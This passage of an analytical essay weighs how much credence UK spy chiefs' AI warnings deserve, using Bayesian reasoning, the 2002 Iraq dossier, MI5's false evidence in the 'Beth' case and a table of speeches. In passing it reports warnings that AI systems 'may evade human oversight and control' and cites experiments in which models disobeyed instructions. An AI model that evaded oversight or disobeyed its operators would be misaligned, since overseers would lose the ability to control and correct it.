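Chiefs also choose what to say for its effect. In his October 2025 speech, which Hull & Humber Chamber posted in full, McCallum gave warnings that may be true but were meant to deter people whom Russia might hire online to commit crimes. He told them, "If you are a proxy, you're disposable," and said that they might not get their money and would not be included in any prisoner exchange.

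Ministers' influence on a speech is harder to detect. In the same speech, days after a collapsed spying case had embarrassed the government, McCallum said there were good security reasons for keeping up a substantive relationship with China. Ministers wanted such a relationship, and a listener can't tell whether he believed this himself or was following their wishes. Adler, who worked alongside MI5, writes that the service "isn't apolitical" because its officers are still a kind of civil servant. But a year later McCallum made a dismissive remark about Russian trolls that contradicted what the Prime Minister had just said about them, so he does not always say what ministers want to hear.

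Chiefs also need money and staff. The services compete with technology companies for AI specialists, and a chief who sounds well informed about frontier AI may find it easier to hire them.

These motives do not explain every warning equally well. Deterrence could explain why McCallum told would-be terrorists that MI5 had caught others using AI. It cannot explain a warning about systems that act on their own, because there is nobody to deter. In October 2025 ministers were promoting the AI industry, so a warning about loss of control was of little use to them. By December 2026 they were campaigning for an international agreement, which made Metreweli's warning in Doha far more useful. Money and recruitment could be motives for any of the speeches.

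A listener who hears a chief mention a risk should ask how likely he would be to mention it if the service did not take it seriously. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the listener starts out thinking it 50% likely that MI5 takes the risk seriously, and that the chief would mention it 80% of the time if MI5 did. If he would also mention it 40% of the time if MI5 did not, perhaps because journalists keep asking about AI, then hearing him mention it should raise the listener's estimate to about 67%. If that 40% were only 8%, the estimate should rise to about 91%.

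### Secrecy and the language of threats

Listeners usually cannot check a spy chief's claim directly. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe part of the reason in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government with secret intelligence about another state's wrongdoing may want to expose the wrongdoing, but publishing the intelligence could reveal how the government got it. It therefore often keeps quiet or makes the accusation without the proof. So when a chief gives no example, that is only weak evidence that the service has none, though a chief who was bluffing could also cite secrecy as the reason for not giving one.

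Governments also release true intelligence to influence people. In a 2022 article in the journal *Survival*, Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire examined how Britain and the United States did this over Ukraine. Before the invasion, both governments publicly described what they thought Russia was about to do. Those warnings were easier to judge than warnings about AI, because the public knew within weeks whether they were right.

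Other research examines what happens when officials call something a security threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe a process they call "securitisation". Someone with authority says that a danger threatens the survival of something people value and argues that it justifies measures normal politics would not allow, and the audience accepts this. If the audience has not yet agreed, they call it only a "securitising move".

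The head of MI5 is about as well placed as anyone to make such a move, but McCallum made only part of it in 2025. He put autonomous AI under "Defending the Realm" but asked for no exceptional measures and warned against hype. Metreweli asked for much more in Doha, including hotlines and safety tests, but these are fairly ordinary diplomacy and regulation.

The theory does not help anyone decide whether the danger is real, because an astronomer warning of a real asteroid heading for London would take people through the same steps. It is more useful as a warning about what may follow. Once officials treat a subject as a security matter, fewer people tend to make the decisions, and they tend to make them in secret. That would be a loss with AI, because much of the best evidence is public and outside researchers can test it.

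### The 2002 Iraq dossier

Tony Blair's government published its dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes on 24 September 2002, six months before the invasion. The dossier drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who endorse assessments for ministers. Its chairman took responsibility for the text. In a foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

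In July 2004 a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported on what had gone wrong. Its members could compare the dossier with the secret assessments. In March 2002 the JIC had told ministers that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy", but the dossier contained no such warning. The Butler Review called the omission a serious weakness and concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them. It did not find that officials had deliberately distorted the evidence.

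The best-known example was the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Officials believed this referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. The Butler Review said the claim should not have appeared without that explanation. MI6 later doubted the chain of sources behind the claim.

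The dossier shows how caveats can disappear between a secret assessment and a public document even when every official involved believes the main point. The same could have happened with AI. When Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent", AISI was telling ministers that it was highly uncertain whether AI could do this. Readers know about the difference only because AISI's letter became public. McCallum's 2025 speech included the caveats, but politicians later dropped them.

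The Butler Review also noted that analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and may have overcompensated afterwards. GCHQ's analysts underestimated how quickly attackers would automate their work with AI, so they and their colleagues could now overcompensate in the same way.

In other ways Iraq is a poor comparison. Blair's ministers needed the public to accept a war, and hardly anyone outside government could inspect Iraq's weapons sites. Nobody was asking the public to accept anything comparable because of AI, and outside researchers can examine many of the models that worry the chiefs. The dossier is therefore a reason to ask what uncertainty a speechwriter may have removed, but little reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary.

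### MI5's false evidence in the "Beth" case

The other case concerns a man the courts call X, a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an MI5 informant. In 2021 the BBC planned to report that he had abused a former partner, known as Beth, and that, to terrorise her, he had told her he worked for MI5. The Attorney General went to court in January 2022 to stop the BBC naming him. To support the application, an MI5 deputy director signed a statement saying the service had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that X was an informant.

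MI5 refuses to comment on any of its informants. Officers have to refuse every time, because if they denied one man's role, a refusal to comment on the next man would look like an admission.

The statement was false. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications had told the BBC's reporter, Daniel De Simone, in several conversations that X was an informant. MI5 repeated the false account to the tribunal hearing Beth's claim and in a separate High Court case. The court learned the truth only because De Simone produced notes and recordings, according to the judgment in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025).

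Even inspectors with access to MI5's secrets have got the facts wrong. The watchdog IPCO correctly wrote in a draft report that MI5 had disclosed X's role, but removed this after MI5 assured it that this was untrue. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* quotes IPCO as saying it had been "misled into amending our draft report".

MI5's own inquiries concluded that staff had made a series of mistakes and that nobody had meant to mislead the court. The judges said they could not rely on those conclusions and asked for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Its report, which the Commissioner's office published on 16 July 2026, found "serious and systemic failures". It also found that the officer had not obtained proper authorisation to tell De Simone, although the judges had understood a year earlier that he had permission. Other people at MI5 had known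 about the disclosure and let the false account persist. According to a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies".

McCallum made his public statement on the settlement with Beth on 17 March 2026, four months before that report. MI5 (2026) quoted him as apologising for "MI5 mistakes in this litigation" and saying, "We relied on incorrect evidence". He also said the service's record keeping had fallen well short of the proper standard. The Centre for Women's Justice, which represented Beth, reported in *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement* that MI5 settled without admitting liability and paid her a confidential sum.

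The evidence was incorrect, as McCallum said, but "incorrect" and "mistakes" are mild words for a false account that officers had allowed to persist. His lawyers had an obvious reason to prefer such words in a settlement, and he may not have known what the July report would find. After it came out, he said that MI5 recognised the seriousness of its failings "without hesitation" (ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). Comparing the two statements gives some idea of how far a chief's prepared text can understate a problem while remaining true.

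MI5's Director General telephoned the BBC's director general and wrongly called its story about X "inaccurate", according to the BBC's *MI5 lied to courts to protect violent neo-Nazi spy*. McCallum has held the post since April 2020, before the affair began. In its summary of findings, IPCO does not accuse him of knowing that the account was false, and he could have been repeating what his staff told him. If so, he was sincere but wrong about something that had happened inside his own organisation, and he depends on his staff at least as much when he talks about AI.

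Carr and the other judges advised that an official who gives evidence on behalf of an agency should name the people the evidence came from and explain what independent checking, if any, the official has done. This advice would improve speeches too, but no chief has done anything like this for a claim about AI. The judges also wrote that courts should respect the agencies' assessments only if they can have "confidence without reservation" in how the agencies prepare them.

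None of this makes it likely that McCallum was lying about AI. MI5's false account was about its own past conduct, which it had a motive to hide, and he had no comparable motive to invent a risk from autonomous systems. The case does weaken his claim in the October 2025 speech that his teams use AI "ethically and responsibly", because that is also a claim about MI5's own conduct, and outsiders cannot check it. A few minutes later, he acknowledged that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 and said that a secret agency has an additional duty to get its evidence right.

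### Five tests, and McCallum's 2025 sentence

Five questions help to judge how firmly a service holds a view that its chief has expressed:

- How certain is the wording? The sentence that makes the claim matters more than the slogan beside it. In Doha, Metreweli said that AI "might accelerate access" to terrible weapons and then that "The peril is real", according to Faisal (2026), in *MI6 Chief Warns AI Poses 'Potentially Catastrophic Risks'*.
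- Does the speaker cite a case? A case gives other people something to check, even if they can see only part of it.
- Do the service's leaders repeat the claim over several years? A chief may mention a topical subject once and drop it.
- Do the other services say the same? This counts for most if they have separate evidence.
- Do money or staff follow? Moving good people from other work is expensive, so a service is less likely to do it for show.

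In October 2025 McCallum said that MI5 needed to scope out "potential future risks" from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control", in the text that Hull & Humber Chamber posted. This is how the sentence does on each test, when he said it and fourteen months later:

| Test | October 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Heavily hedged | Bolder about what AI could become, still with no probability |
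| A case | None | None from MI5, though companies had reported agents breaking into other organisations' computers |
| Repetition | New | Repeated once, with an argument |
| Other services | No other chief had said it | MI6's chief had; GCHQ's had not |
| Money or staff | None named | AITAC, with no published budget |

He was specific elsewhere in the same speech, describing six Bulgarians convicted of working for Russia. He gave no example for AI, and the need to protect sources does not really explain this, since researchers had already published experiments in which models disobeyed instructions. He may have left them out for lack of time, or because they were not MI5's findings.

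Someone who heard the sentence in October 2025 could fairly have concluded little more than that MI5 was interested in the subject. A year later, the evidence that the service took it seriously was stronger, mainly because McCallum had set up a centre. The repetition added a little to that evidence, though speechwriters often start from the previous year's text.

MI6's support is weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier calculation, one chief's warning raised the listener's estimate from 50% to 67%. A second, equally strong warning would raise it to 80% if the second service had reached its view independently, but would barely raise it if both chiefs were repeating what AISI had told them. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, since both services work with AISI but MI6 also has its own contacts in the AI companies.

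These tests can show only what a service believes. The claims about Iraq's weapons would have passed all of them, yet were largely wrong. The wording was certain, the dossier gave specific examples, officials had made similar claims for years, American intelligence agencies agreed, and the government sent troops. A chief's sincerity does not settle whether AI systems could escape control, which is a question for people who can test those systems.

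### The main speeches compared

A dash means the speaker does not appear to have raised the subject. The row for October 2024 relies on a trade body's summary, so its dashes are less certain than most.

| Speech | Misuse | Own use | Loss of control | Certainty | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, MI6, December 2018 | Data analysis can expose spies | AI makes human agents more important | — | Firm about agents | None named |
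| Moore, MI6, November 2021 | A worldwide surveillance web | MI6 needs outside technology | — | Firm | Sought help from companies |
| Moore, MI6, July 2023 | Hostile states' reckless use of AI | AI supports officers' judgement | — | Firm about agents, unsure where AI leads | None named |
| McCallum, MI5, October 2023 | Influence, terrorism, dangerous knowledge | — | — | Tentative | Called for partnerships |
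| Keast-Butler, GCHQ, May 2024 | Fraud, child abuse, ransomware, disinformation | Improving GCHQ's work | — | Firm: already happening | Described GCHQ's existing jobs |
| McCallum, MI5, October 2024 | — | Finding threats in large volumes of data | — | Firm about own use | None named |
| McCallum, MI5, October 2025 | Propaganda, weapons research, elections, hacking | Searching images and messages | Systems that "may evade" control | Firm on misuse, hedged on control | "We're on the case" |
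| Metreweli, MI6, December 2025 | Personalised tools of conflict and control | AI supports officers | — | Mostly about what could happen | None named |
| Keast-Butler, GCHQ, May 2026 | AI exposes flaws in essential technology | Frontier AI in GCHQ's operations | Only a mention of "greater system autonomy" | Firm about flaws | Blueprint for a national AI cyber defence |
| McCallum, MI5, October 2026 | Hacking, propaganda, attack planning, bioweapons | — | AI as a risk in itself | Firm on attempts, an argument on control | Set up AITAC |
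| Metreweli, MI6, December 2026 | Weapons, infrastructure, cryptography | — | AI might advance beyond human control | "Might" on weapons, "imminent" on self-improvement | Proposals to other countries and companies |

The chiefs mentioned misuse in ten of the eleven speeches, but their three clear warnings about loss of control all date from October 2025 or later. McCallum gave two of those warnings, and both times he was firmer about misuse. Metreweli was less consistent in her Doha speech. She was definite that people were using AI "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust" (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*) and tentative about weapons, but she was firmest about recursive self-improvement, for which the public evidence was probably thinnest.

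Only two of the speeches, both in 2026, announced something new that the chief's own service was building to deal with AI threats. GCHQ's planned defence is against cyberattacks, and loss of control is probably only part of AITAC's work. The services' public commitments therefore still address misuse far more than loss of control.

### Whether a chief speaks for the service

The speeches may show only what a few individuals think. MI5 has thousands of staff, who presumably disagree about AI as much as anyone else does. Metreweli studied AI and used to run MI6's technology branch, so she might be more worried about AI than most of her officers are.

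Speeches are the strongest evidence of the service's view where successive chiefs agree. Younger, Moore and Metreweli had different careers, and their speeches span seven years, but each said that AI would not replace human agents. MI6 is very unlikely to have appointed three people who happened to share a private opinion on this, so the view clearly belongs to the service, even if it also suits the service to hold it.

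Warnings about loss of control have not passed that test in any of the three services, because only one head of MI5 and one head of MI6 have given them. But both chiefs changed what they said while in office. McCallum gave updates in 2021 and 2022 without mentioning AI, and Metreweli spoke about AI in December 2025 without warning that it might escape control. Both therefore had earlier chances to voice the fear if they had long held it privately. Something changed in between, which could be what AI systems were doing, what the chiefs' staff told them or what ministers wanted. Ministers' wishes explain McCallum's change less well than Metreweli's, because his came before ministers were campaigning on the subject.

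MI5 and MI6 also do different work, which makes it a little harder to attribute the warnings to one person's enthusiasm. GCHQ's silence is some evidence against a view common to all three services. It is also some evidence that the chiefs are not all repeating a government message, since Keast-Butler would then have repeated it too. Most likely, each chief talks about the part of the problem closest to the service's work. This explains GCHQ's focus on software flaws very well, but it explains MI6's warnings less well, because AI research inside companies is very different from recruiting foreign agents.

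McCallum's wording in 2025 suggests that he distinguished his opinions from MI5's work. He said "we" when he described the need to scope out the risks, and "I" when he called himself a technology optimist and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The following year he claimed to speak for both himself and MI5 when he said that neither was easily alarmed. But a chief can say "we" about something that most of the staff have never discussed.

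In practice, whether a view is personal or the service's matters less for a chief than for most employees. McCallum decides how MI5 spends much of its time, and AITAC's analysts will have to study the AI threat whether or not their colleagues share his concern. If the concern is mainly his, it should fade after he leaves. His predecessor served for seven years, and McCallum had served for more than six and a half by December 2026, so his successor may soon have to decide whether to keep AITAC and whether to continue warning about loss of control.
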